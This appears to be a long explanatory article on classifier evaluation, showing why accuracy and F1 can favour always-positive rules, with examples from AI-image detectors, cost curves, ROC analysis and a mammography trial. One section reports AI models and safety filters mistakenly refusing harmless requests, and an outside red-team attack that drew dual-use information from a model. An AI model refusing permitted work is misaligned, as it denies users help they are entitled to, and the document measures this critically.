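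A program that calls every image fake has an accuracy of 79% and an F1 of 0.88 on this set. Only three of the 36 systems had a higher accuracy, and only those three had a higher F1. The last column of the table shows what each accuracy would be if the set had 21 fakes and 79 real images and the two error rates stayed the same.

| System | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy with the mix reversed |
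|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 | 96% | 0.975 | 88% |
| Reality Defender | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 | 85% | 0.898 | 89% |
| dima806 | 79 of 79 | 19 of 21 | 81% | 0.893 | 29% |
| **Always fake** | 79 of 79 | 21 of 21 | 79% | 0.883 | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71 of 79 | 21 of 21 | 71% | 0.830 | 19% |
| TruthScan | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 49% | 0.523 | 86% |
| DeCLIP | 0 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 21% | 0 | 79% |

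(Neural Defend gave no verdict on one of the fakes, and Deshmukh and colleagues left that image out of its scores.)

The open-source detector dima806 ranks third on accuracy, but it called every image fake except 2 of the 21 real photographs. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was less accurate than always answering "fake" would have been, because all eight images it called real were fake. A reader who saw only its 71% accuracy might think it a mediocre but usable detector.

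DeCLIP, a published academic detector, called all 100 images in this set real, just as the always-negative classifier did, and scored 21%. If the proportions of real and fake images were reversed, it would have scored 79% by giving the same answer to every image.

Some systems resembled the random rule, which has equal detection and false alarm rates. One open-source detector, yaya_source, flagged 87% of the fakes and 81% of the real photographs. Another, haywoodsloan_deploy, flagged 33% and 29%. Both were poor at telling the two groups apart. Their accuracies still differed widely, at 73% and 41%, mainly because most of the images were fake and yaya_source flagged far more images.

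The accuracy of TruthScan, a commercial service, was 30 points lower than that of the constant answer. It missed 51 of the 79 fakes but raised no false alarms on this set. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image, was 0.923. Its scores separate the two groups well, but it missed many fakes because few of them scored above the threshold of 0.5 that Deshmukh and colleagues applied. A newspaper that wants to catch some fakes without accusing honest photographers could use TruthScan but not dima806, even though dima806's accuracy was 32 points higher.

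*The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* recommends that any new model should beat the best rule that ignores its input. The comparison is worth making because 81% looks much less impressive to a reader who knows that such a rule would score 79%. But when the measure is accuracy, it is too strict as a test of whether a detector has any value, and both Finley and TruthScan would fail it. To show that it uses its input at all, a detector must flag positives at a higher rate than negatives, by more than chance would explain.

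VendorBench-100 is a small test. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each system once, calculated no confidence intervals and describe the set as a stress test rather than an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use. They chose difficult images, and 78 of the 100 are no more than 256 pixels along the longer side, which removes fine detail that some detectors rely on. With 21 real photographs, each false alarm adds almost five percentage points to the false alarm rate, so the ranking of dima806 relative to the constant answer means very little. GLM-5.2's result is less likely to be due to chance. If it cleared half of such photographs on average, the probability of its clearing none of 21 would be about one in two million.

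### Test sets that contain only positives

As the prevalence in a test set rises to 100%, the always-positive classifier's accuracy, precision and F1 all rise to 100%. At that point accuracy equals the detection rate, and the false alarm rate is undefined because there are no negative cases to divide by. A developer who generates 10,000 pictures and counts how many a detector flags is running this kind of test. A high score could mean that the detector recognises generated pictures or that it flags every picture.

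Such test sets are common because people tend to collect examples of what worries them. AI laboratories, for instance, train language models to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud or self-harm. If a harmful request is the target and a refusal is the alarm, a model that refused every request, including one for a cake recipe, would get a perfect score on a set of harmful requests but be worthless as a product. The laboratories therefore also test their models on harmless requests, usually ones that touch on sensitive subjects, and publish both results in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests.

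Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives results for harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested the models with no system prompt (standing instructions) on the API, the interface for programmers, and with the site's usual system prompt on claude.ai, the consumer website.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests: API | claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests: API | claude.ai |
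|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not available | 0.03% | not available |

A model that refused everything would have 100% in all four columns. One that refused nothing would have 0% in the last two, as Fable 5.1 does on the API. Neither that 0% nor a perfect score on harmful requests shows by itself that a model can distinguish between the two kinds of request, but the two results together show that Fable 5.1 can.

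For every model tested on both, the claude.ai results are better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, the system prompt adds about 34 mistaken refusals per 10,000 harmless requests of this sensitive kind. Testing only harmful requests would miss this drawback.

The first pair of columns only approximates a detection rate, because a model can respond harmlessly without refusing, or refuse and still fail. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API to questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injection but described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and flagged many such answers even when they discouraged drug use.

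These figures also leave out the separate filters that Anthropic runs around the model in normal use. According to the system card, the cybersecurity filters for Fable 5.1 raise fewer false alarms than those for Fable 5 did at launch, but still block some harmless requests. Users could therefore meet mistaken refusals more often than the table suggests. Fable 5's biology filter had already blocked harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

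Outside testers of such filters often use only requests that the filter is supposed to stop. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried to extract information from Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful queries and 100 "dual-use" ones, whose answers can be used for good or harm. Its automated attacker got useful information for two of the 200, both dual-use. A filter that blocked every request would have reduced that number to zero. In another Gray Swan test, however, Fable 5.1 identified known vulnerabilities in code, which Anthropic's policy allows, so its filter is unlikely to be blocking everything.

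The second figure can change what a reader concludes about a new model. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the legitimate ones. A test set containing only malicious requests would have shown only the improvement. Without the size of both changes, nobody can tell whether Sonnet 5 had become better at recognising malicious requests or just more likely to refuse any request.

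OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra a "Pareto improvement" on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning a change that improves at least one thing and makes nothing worse. A developer can't achieve that just by making a model refuse more, unless the older model was already refusing every legitimate request. The harmful requests in the benchmark are conversations that OpenAI's earlier models handled poorly, so the scores don't measure how often Astra fails in everyday use.

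### Why F1 favours flagging everything

Machine-learning researchers often report F1 when the target is rare, because a program that never raises an alarm scores zero on it. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The F1 formula does not include correct negatives, so the large number of easy negatives that gave the always-negative classifier 98.2% accuracy cannot raise F1. But the always-positive classifier gets the highest F1 of any rule that ignores its input, even when almost every case is negative.

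Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove this in a few lines. Suppose that a of the n cases are positive, and that a program with no useful information flags c cases. Each flag has a probability of a/n of being correct, so the expected number of true positives is c × a/n. The denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of flagged cases plus the number of positive cases, or c + a. The expected score is therefore

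expected F1 = 2 × (a/n) × c / (a + c).

The fraction c / (a + c) increases with c, so the program should flag all n cases to get the highest score. With c = n and p = a/n, that score is 2p / (1 + p), as in the first table.

When 100 of the 1,000 photographs show cats, flagging 100 photographs at random gives an expected F1 of 0.10, flagging 500 gives 0.17 and flagging all 1,000 gives 0.18. Flagging more photographs at random raises the expected detection rate and leaves precision at about 10%, so F1, the harmonic mean of the two, rises. Accuracy falls from 82% to 50% and then to 10%.

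How much this matters depends on the prevalence. The always-positive classifier's F1 is 0.02 at 1% prevalence, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%, which looks excellent. Lipton and colleagues remark that if a trivial system scores 0.9, people can adjust their idea of a good score. They can do so only if they know the prevalence. Ebert and Milne similarly criticize F1 because the same score can be better than chance in one setting and worse in another. For example, GLM-5.2's F1 of 0.830 on VendorBench-100 is below the 0.883 that flagging everything would score, while Detector A's 0.71 is far above the 0.18 that flagging everything would score on its photographs.

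F1 also depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. With "fake" as the positive class, dima806 has an F1 of 0.893. With "real" as the positive class, it has 2 true positives, no false positives and 19 false negatives, so its F1 is 0.17. Its accuracy is 81% either way.

Choosing a cut-off to maximize F1 can also lead to more false alarms from detectors that do use their input. Suppose a detector gives each case a calibrated probability, meaning that about 20% of the cases to which it assigns 20% are positive. Lipton and colleagues show that such a detector gets its highest F1 by flagging every case whose probability is at least half that F1. If its highest F1 is 0.4, it should flag every case with at least a 20% chance of being positive, even though most of the flags near that cut-off will be wrong. Weaker detectors have lower cut-offs, and a detector with no information should flag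 everything.

The theorem concerns averages, so a developer who tunes a detector on a small collection can still end up with one that flags almost nothing. Suppose a program assigns random scores to 1,000 photographs, ten of which show cats. If the highest-scoring photograph happens to show a cat, flagging it alone gives an F1 of 0.18, about nine times the F1 from flagging everything. The developer would then set the cut-off too high, and the detector would do badly on new photographs. Lipton and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with a million cases when the target was rare enough.

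In their main example, which uses real labels, Lipton and colleagues trained a program to tag biomedical articles with any of 26,853 subject terms. They chose a separate cut-off for each term to maximize the average of the terms' F1 scores. The program then assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The researchers had compressed the training data to save computing time, which can erase the rare words that would identify such articles. With almost no information about platypuses, the program got its best F1 for the term by applying it to any article with a probability of at least 0.023%. That F1 was below 0.0005. Nobody would have used a platypus detector with that score, but it had almost no effect on an average over 26,853 terms.

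## Why a detector needs at least two numbers

Accuracy and F1 can both rank a program that ignores its input above a useful detector. They go wrong in different ways, but each compresses two facts about a detector into one number. The case for reporting at least two numbers has four premises:

1. At a fixed threshold, a detector's miss rate and its false alarm rate are separate facts, and neither determines the other.
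2. Any single score that varies smoothly with the two rates gives the same value to many different pairs of rates.
3. Which of two pairs is better depends on how common the target is and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.
4. People who read an evaluation often face a different prevalence, or different costs, from the people who wrote it.

If all four are true, a reader can work out which detector to use from the two rates, but may not be able to from the score alone. An evaluation should therefore report both rates.

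Drummond and Holte (2005) point out in *Cost Curves* that even a two-class problem has two types of error, which can occur in any combination. On 1,000 photographs with 100 cats, a detector can miss anywhere from 0 to 100 cats and raise anywhere from 0 to 900 false alarms. That allows 101 × 901 = 91,001 possible results, but accuracy can take only 1,001 values. Changing a detector's threshold can change both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate, but knowing one rate at one threshold still doesn't give the other.

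A single score that varies without jumps must give the same value to different pairs of error rates. Each pair is a point in a square, with the miss rate along one side and the false alarm rate along the other. Suppose the score is 1 at the corner where both rates are zero and 0 at the opposite corner, where the detector is always wrong. Along any route between these corners, the score must equal 0.7 somewhere, so two routes that meet only at their ends contain two different pairs that score 0.7. There are infinitely many such routes, so infinitely many pairs score 0.7, and the same is true of every other value between 0 and 1.

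The proof requires the score to be smooth because otherwise a single number could encode both rates. For example, someone could write the digits of the two rates one after the other, so that a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% become 8,005. Both rates can still be read from that score, so it is really two numbers written as one.

### What each mistake costs

It would not matter that different detectors share a score if they were equally useful. To compare their usefulness, suppose that every miss has one cost, every false alarm has another, and correct answers cost nothing. Multiplying each part of the overall error rate by the cost of that error gives the average cost per case, where p is again the prevalence:

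expected cost = p × cost of a miss × miss rate + (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm × false alarm rate.

Provost and Fawcett use this formula in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* to compare classifiers. If both costs are 1, it gives the overall error rate, so anyone who picks the most accurate detector is treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Their counterexample is a mushroom classifier, for which calling a poisonous mushroom edible is far worse than the reverse. They find it hard to imagine any task in which the two errors matter equally. That is probably too strong, since someone sorting holiday photographs into cats and dogs may consider both errors equally bad.

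Detectors A, B and C are all 93.5% accurate on the 1,000 photographs. The table gives their total costs and those of the two constant answers.

| | Misses | False alarms | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | Cost if a false alarm costs 10 and a miss 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector A** | 20 | 45 | 65 | 245 | 470 |
| **Detector B** | 60 | 5 | 65 | 605 | 110 |
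| **Detector C** | 0 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 650 |
| **Always negative** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| **Always positive** | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 9,000 |

The three detectors are equally accurate, so the choice between them depends on which kind of error does more harm. When misses are more harmful, C's errors do the least total harm, and B's do about nine times as much. When false alarms are more harmful, the order reverses, and C's errors do about six times as much harm as B's. Misses matter more to an owner searching camera footage for a lost cat, while false alarms matter more to a gardener whose sprinkler turns on when the program detects a cat, because it could soak the postman by mistake.

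The gardener should use none of the three, because B, the cheapest of them, costs 110, and a program that never raises an alarm costs 100. Drummond and Holte call the conditions in which a classifier beats both never raising an alarm and always raising one its operating range. On these photographs, B is cheaper than never raising an alarm only while a false alarm costs less than eight misses. The limit is about 1.8 misses for A and 1.5 for C. Flagging everything becomes cheaper than B once a miss costs as much as about 15 false alarms, and cheaper than A at about 43. It never becomes cheaper than C, because C also misses no cats.

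Prevalence can change the ranking as well. Suppose a miss still counts as much as ten false alarms and the detectors keep their rates, but only ten of the 1,000 photographs show a cat. The average weighted error totals are then 69.5 for A, 65.5 for B and 71.5 for C, so C goes from the lowest total to the highest.

Provost and Fawcett give the condition under which two detectors cost the same:

(difference in detection rate) / (difference in false alarm rate) = ((1 − p) × cost of a false alarm) / (p × cost of a miss).

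The left side describes the detectors, and the right side describes the conditions in which they are used. Going from B to C raises the detection rate by 60 points and the false alarm rate by 6.67, so the left side is 9. C has the lower expected loss when the right side is below 9, and B does when it is above 9. With 10% prevalence and both errors counted equally, the right side is exactly 9, which is why the two tie in accuracy. With 1% prevalence and misses that count ten times as much as false alarms, it is 9.9, and B is slightly better.

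Detector A never has a lower expected cost than both B and C, whatever the error costs and the prevalence. Its rates lie on a straight line between theirs, and Provost and Fawcett prove that a user can reach any point on such a line by choosing randomly between the two detectors. Someone who randomly assigns two-thirds of the photographs to C and the rest to B will, on average, miss 20 cats and raise 45 false alarms, the same as A. A user who already has B and C can therefore do without A, and can tell this from the rates without knowing the costs.

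### Evaluators and users have different costs

Drummond and Holte compare two programs trained on a set of Japanese credit applications, 44.5% of which the lender had approved. 1R uses a rule based on a single attribute, and C4.5 builds a decision tree. Their error rates are equal when the share of approvals is 44.5%, so a researcher who tested them on data with that mix would report a tie. 1R makes fewer mistakes than C4.5 when the share is larger, and more when it is smaller.

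A bank could not assume its own share is 44.5%. In a similar German dataset the share is 70%, and Drummond and Holte think it plausible that neither figure reflects real lending. They also mention a dataset for finding certain DNA sites that has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, although the ratio in real DNA is more like 1 to 20.

Costs also vary between users and over time. Provost and Fawcett write that in fraud detection, the amount of fraud changes from month to month, and the costs depend on staffing and reimbursement rules. A developer who publishes an evaluation can't know what these figures will be when someone installs the system a year later.

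Meteorologists make a related distinction between a forecast's skill, meaning how closely forecasts and events go together, and its value, which depends on a particular user's costs (Stephenson, 2000, *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*). A skilful forecast may be worthless to a given user. Stephenson concludes that Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts had real skill, but that this does not show they were useful to anyone.

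If one detector were nearly always better on both error rates, how serious each kind of error is would seldom affect the choice. In the 1990s, researchers usually compared learning programs by their accuracy on shared datasets. Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) challenged this practice in *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*. They took ten datasets from a standard repository, each with at least 250 cases and hard enough that decision trees were less than 95% accurate. On each dataset they trained single decision trees, groups of trees that vote, a simple probabilistic method called naive Bayes, and programs that copy the labels of the most similar known cases. They then compared the programs at every threshold.

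Only one of the ten datasets had a program that was at least as good as all the others throughout. On Satimage, a satellite dataset, the best program changed six times as the penalties for errors and the prevalence varied. Provost and Fawcett also cite a 1997 study in which Andrew Bradley compared six learning methods on six medical datasets and found no overall winner on any of them.

These results were a good reason to doubt the accuracy rankings of the time. They don't show how often today's image detectors change places, and even then some programs were so close that picking the wrong one would have made little difference. But reversals still occur. CNNSpot and UnivFD had almost the same accuracy on the Chameleon pictures, but they made such different mistakes that most users would prefer one to the other.

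### When one number is enough

Someone who knows the prevalence and the costs of both types of error can choose a detector by expected cost alone, even if the two error rates are not reported. But a second user with different costs would need those rates to calculate their own expected cost.

Expected cost also weights every miss equally, although missing a fast-growing tumour is worse than missing one that would never have caused symptoms. Provost and Fawcett acknowledge this and suggest counting the more serious cases several times. The formula likewise weights the hundredth false alarm the same as the first, which is wrong if the staff who check alarms have limited time.

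Suppose the staff can check 125 of every 1,000 photographs. Detector A flags 125 and finds 80 cats, while B flags 45 and finds 40. C flags 165, so some of its alarms would go unchecked. If the staff check C's alarms in no particular order, they will find about 76 cats. A is therefore the best of the three when each is used alone, although it never beats both of the others under the cost formula. A user needs both rates and the prevalence to work this out, because together they determine the number of alarms.

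If one detector has both a lower miss rate and a lower false alarm rate than another, its expected loss is lower at any prevalence and for any positive weights on the two errors. On Chameleon, the commercial detector ARCAS 1B beats UnivFD on both rates, so we can choose between them without deciding how serious each error is.

CNNSpot has a slightly lower false alarm rate than ARCAS 1B (0.75% against 1.06%), but it detects fewer than 10% of the generated pictures. On that collection, ARCAS 1B finds about 9,560 more of them and raises about 46 more false alarms, so CNNSpot is preferable only to someone for whom a false alarm is worse than about 200 misses. ARCAS 1B is therefore the easy choice for almost everybody, but you need both rates to see why. A detector with higher accuracy on the same test set must be better on at least one of the rates, but not necessarily on both.

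### The appeal of a single ranking

Drummond argues in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* that a score must be objective and also measure something people care about, and that researchers, referees and users care about too many different things for one score to cover. Drummond grants that a single score is objective, in the sense that anyone who repeats the experiment will rank the programs in the same order. Pairs of rates don't always give an order, and nobody can rank B and C until someone decides how much each type of error matters.

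In the blog post *ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC*, machine-learning researcher John Langford summarised a discussion with Foster Provost about the merits of accuracy and the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate over all thresholds. The arguments for the curve are that error costs are often poorly known, test data often differ from the data in use, and the ranking of learning methods rarely stays the same when costs change. The arguments for accuracy are that people understand it immediately and have little time for comparisons full of conditions. Accuracy also directly measures the definite decisions a classifier must make, while a curve brings in hypothetical costs that may never apply.

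Most of these objections to the curve have little force against a pair of rates at one threshold. The pair describes the decisions the detector actually made, and it comes from the same test as accuracy, with no hypothetical costs. The effect of one more mistake is also easy to see. If Detector A misses another cat, its detection rate falls from 80% to 79%. Readers' lack of time is a better objection, but two percentages don't take much longer to read than one. The organisers of a public ranking do need something to sort by. They could use expected cost, state the costs they assumed, and print both rates so that others can re-sort the list.

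Langford's post makes two further points for accuracy that are harder to rebut. First, the error rate for a class is unreliable when the test set contains few cases of that class, whereas accuracy uses every case. Second, accuracy extends easily to many classes. With three classes there are six ways to mistake one for another, and with ten there are 90, so listing every error rate soon becomes impractical. The argument for two numbers applies to detectors, which have only two possible answers.

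### Two numbers are a minimum

A full description of a confusion matrix needs three quantities, because three of its four counts can vary freely once the total number of cases is fixed. The detection rate and the false alarm rate provide only two. Stephenson adds the ratio of events forecast to events observed, which is 1.96 for Finley's tornado forecasts.

Prevalence (p) works equally well as the third quantity. The share of cases that a detector flags is p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate, and dividing this share by p gives Stephenson's ratio. Anyone who knows the two rates can therefore calculate the ratio from the prevalence. They can also calculate the prevalence from the ratio, unless the false alarm rate is zero.

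An evaluation should state the prevalence in its test set so that readers can check its accuracy and precision against its Type I and Type II error rates. Readers who plan to use the detector elsewhere can then substitute the local prevalence and keep the two error rates, provided the local cases are about as difficult.

### AI-supported mammography

In breast screening, a false alarm means recalling a healthy woman for more tests, and a miss means sending a woman with cancer home. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could reduce radiologists' reading workload without making either error more common.

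*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, the program Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to display the marks only after reading the images themselves. The radiologists decided whom to recall.

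The researchers could count the cancers found and the false alarms fairly soon, since a recalled woman has further tests. Misses took longer to count because the team waited at least two years for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines these results with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues and the interval cancer numbers in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

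| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Standard double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (misses) | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer (false alarms) | 772 | 765 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers, with about the same false alarm rate and 44% fewer readings. Accuracy calculated from the same counts was 98.39% in the AI-supported group (854 mistakes) and 98.38% in the other (858 mistakes). Anyone who compared the two methods by accuracy alone would conclude that the software had made no difference. Recalling nobody would have been more accurate than either method, at about 99.2% in the AI-supported group and 99.3% in the other.

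A screening service hardly needs to weigh misses against false alarms to choose between the two methods, because one has a higher detection rate and their false alarm rates are almost identical. But it does need to know which cancers the detection rate includes. Random assignment should have produced two groups with roughly equal numbers of cancers, yet the AI-supported group had 420 known cancers and the other had 355. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

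Chance may explain some of the gap, but the software probably also helped radiologists find cancers that would have stayed hidden until the next screening or later. Finding such a cancer early may save a woman's life, or it may lead to treatment for a tumour that would never have harmed her, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive. The other 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue, and the low-grade cancers of this type, which raise the most concern about overdiagnosis, did not increase. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses set out to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

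The evidence that the software reduced misses is weaker than the difference in detection rates suggests. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a fall of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. The trial therefore did not establish a reduction, although ecancer presents it as one. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that interval cancers would not increase by more than 20%, and the trial did show that. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 20 mm or otherwise locally advanced (38 against 48). Such misses probably do the most harm, but the researchers reported these differences only as a description.

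The figures measure radiologists working with the software, and would be quite different for the software alone. The software gave 3,800 women the highest risk score, but the radiologists recalled only 1,110 women from the whole group. Since the group had 420 known cancers, recalling everyone with the highest score would have produced at least 3,380 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of at least 6.4%. The radiologists in the trial were mostly experienced, and they used one program and one make of mammography machine in one country.

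England is now running a larger trial, called EDITH. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment had begun by early December.

In an earlier British comparison, choosing between AI and a radiologist does require weighing missed cancers against false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services and compared it with the first radiologist to read each one. The software detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the radiologists, but it had a higher false alarm rate (5.7% versus 4.8%). Both detection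 rates are lower than in MASAI, at least partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, which gave more cancers time to appear and count as misses.

The study also reports the number of cancers found per 1,000 women, 9.33 for the software and 7.54 for the first reader. Dividing either figure by the matching detection rate gives a prevalence of about 1.7%. Among 10,000 women, the software would find about 18 more cancers than the first reader and raise about 88 more false alarms, or roughly five for each additional cancer. The first reader would be more accurate, at 94.3% against 93.6%, but anyone who thinks missing a cancer is worse than five false alarms should prefer the software. A screening service might well accept more than five, because another reader can still overrule a false alarm at this stage, so it usually does less harm than an unnecessary recall.

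## How the threshold trades misses against false alarms

Detectors A, B and C each have one detection rate and one false alarm rate. Most real detectors can have many such pairs, because they score every case and raise an alarm when the score is above an adjustable threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps all the existing alarms and adds new ones, usually some correct and some false, so both rates rise. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

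Detector D is another invented cat-finder. Its scores for pictures without a cat follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for cat pictures follow a bell curve of the same width with a mean of 2. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups completely. A threshold of 1 is one standard deviation below the mean for cat pictures and one above the mean for the others, so Detector D flags 84% of the cat pictures and 16% of the others. Raising the threshold to 2 reduces these shares to 50% and 2.3%.

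| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below every score (always positive) | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 0 | 97.7% | 50% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 97.2% |
| 2.33 | 37.2% | 1% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.13% | 99.03% |
| 3.30 | 9.7% | 0.05% | 99.05% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 99.02% |
| Above every score (always negative) | 0% | 0% | 99% |

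### The ROC curve

Each row of the table is an operating point. The ROC curve shows the operating points for all possible thresholds, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from the radar engineers who developed the method in the Second World War.

The always-negative classifier is at the bottom left corner of the square, where both rates are zero, and the always-positive classifier is at the top right corner, where both are 100%. Every ROC curve runs between these two corners. Classifiers that guess at random lie on the diagonal connecting them, because their two rates are equal. A perfect detector would reach the top left corner.

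Detector D's curve rises steeply and then flattens. The detection rate climbs from 0% to 50% as the false alarm rate goes from 0% to 2.3%, but it gains only 2.3 percentage points as the false alarm rate goes from 50% to 100%.

A program that answers only yes or no has a single point instead of a curve, and its users can't trade one error for the other except by sometimes ignoring its answer. The same program can look like two different ones when it is reported at two thresholds. Someone who saw only "84% detection, 16% false alarms" and "50% detection, 2.3% false alarms" could easily think they came from different programs.

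### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

A detector doesn't have to flag the highest scores. It could flag any set of pictures, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best set for a given false alarm rate. It relies on the **likelihood ratio**, which is how many times as common an observation x is among positives as among negatives:

L(x) = (probability of x among positives) / (probability of x among negatives).

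Suppose a user will accept a false alarm rate of at most α. By the lemma, no detector within this limit has a higher detection rate than one that flags x whenever L(x) exceeds a constant k, set so that the false alarm rate is exactly α.

Suppose a program can sort pictures into only four kinds, and the user will accept a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Kind of picture | Share of cat pictures | Share of other pictures | Likelihood ratio |
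|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers and pointed ears | 40% | 1% | 40 |
| Pointed ears only | 30% | 4% | 7.5 |
| Fur only | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| None of these | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

Flagging the first two kinds of picture reaches the 5% limit on false alarms and finds 70% of the cats. Flagging only the pictures with just fur reaches the same limit but finds 20%. For each percentage point of false alarm rate, flagging pictures with pointed ears adds 7.5 points to the detection rate, while flagging those with just fur adds 4. Swapping fur pictures for pointed-ear pictures therefore raises the detection rate by 3.5 points for each point of false alarm rate reassigned.

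The general proof uses the same swap. Let R be the set of observations that the likelihood-ratio rule flags, and S the set that another rule with the same false alarm rate flags. Both rules flag the observations in the overlap, so we can ignore those. The rest of R and the rest of S must contain the same share, m, of the negatives. Every observation in the rest of R has a likelihood ratio above k, so the rest of R contains a share of at least k × m of the positives. Every observation in the rest of S has a ratio of k or less, so the rest of S contains a share of at most k × m. R therefore contains at least as many positives as S. If the other rule has a lower false alarm rate, the rest of S contains fewer negatives, and the conclusion still holds.

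Neyman and Pearson used calculus to find what the boundary of the best set must look like, then made this comparison to show that the set is the best. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) gives a short modern version of the second step.

For Detector D, the likelihood ratio of a score x is e^(2x − 2), which increases with x, so flagging the highest scores is the same as flagging the highest likelihood ratios. At a false alarm rate of 1%, no rule that uses only these scores can find more than 37% of the cats. A program that gets more information out of the pictures could do better.

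Developers can't calculate the likelihood ratio for real images because nobody knows how probable a particular photograph is among all cat pictures. But they don't need its exact value. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that any score that ranks cases in the same order as the ratio leads to the same decisions, and there are infinitely many such scores.

The lemma compares one description of the negatives with one of the positives. When there are several kinds of positive, a different set may be best for each. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, an investigator tests whether a population's mean equals a stated value. High sample averages are the best evidence that the true mean is higher, and low averages are the best evidence that it is lower, so no single set is best against both alternatives. Similarly, the best rule for detecting pictures from one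 AI image generator may not be the best for another.

### The threshold that maximises accuracy

The lemma leaves open which false alarm rate to accept. If the prevalence p and the costs of the two errors are known, the detector with the lowest expected cost flags a case when its likelihood ratio is above

k = ((1 − p) × cost of a false alarm) / (p × cost of a miss).

This quantity also determines the choice between two detectors under Provost and Fawcett's condition. For Detector D, it corresponds to a score of 1 + ln(k) / 2, where ln is the natural logarithm.

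Accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, so at 1% prevalence k is 99 and the best threshold is 3.30. A score of 3.30 is 99 times as common among pictures with cats as among pictures without, but there are 99 times as many pictures without cats, so a picture with that score is equally likely to show a cat or not. Accuracy is always highest when the detector raises an alarm only if a cat is more likely than not.

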